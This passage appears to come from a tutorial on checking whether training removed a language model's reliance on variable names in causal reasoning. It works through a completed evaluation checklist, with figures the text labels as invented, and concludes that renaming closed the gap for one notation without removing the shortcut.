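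A harder version would leave out the statement and the warning and vary the number of rows. As in the earlier example with odds of 99 to 1, the model should answer as the names suggest when there are few rows and change its answer once the data outweigh them. When Ma and colleagues ran a version of this test on numerical prediction, four of the five models behaved consistently with Bayesian updating.

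### A completed checklist

Suppose a team trains a model on causal questions with both renamed and omitted variables, and reports that the renaming gap on 500 test questions has fallen from 9 points to 1. The figures in this example are invented.

| Check | Result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracies | From 68% and 59% to 81% and 80% | Good: both rose |
| Accuracy by gold answer | 82% on "yes" questions, 79% on "no" questions | Good: not a constant answer |
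| Questions whose correctness changes | From 75 to 35 | Better, but 7% still depend on the names |
| 95% interval for the remaining gap | −1.3 to 3.3 points | Good: a large gap is unlikely |
| Held-out graphs | 74% with names, 73% with placeholders | Mixed: no gap, but lower accuracy |
| New naming style | Gap of 7 points | Poor: the model learned one notation |
| Unseen benchmark | Gap from 20 to 18 points, interval for the fall −2 to 6 | No clear transfer |
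| One alteration at a time | Gap of 1 point with renaming alone, 8 with omission alone | Renaming closed the gap |
| Equal amount of unaltered data | 80% with names, 72% with placeholders | Practice explains the rise with names, not the smaller gap |
| Reading the answers | A program read 99% of replies | Good |
| Premises deleted | 58% correct, where chance is 50% | Poor: names or wording still reveal some answers |
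| Premises changed, names kept | Both answers correct in 70% of pairs | Fair: the model usually responds to the evidence |
| School mathematics, 1,000 questions | From 52% to 51%, interval for the change −3 to 1 points | Good: no large loss |
| Questions that need reliable names | From 84% to 78%, interval for the change −9 to −3 points | Poor: the model lost useful knowledge |

The team could fairly claim that renaming taught the model to answer this kind of question as well with one style of placeholder as with the original names, but not that it removed the shortcut. The team should also report the six-point loss on questions where the names were useful.
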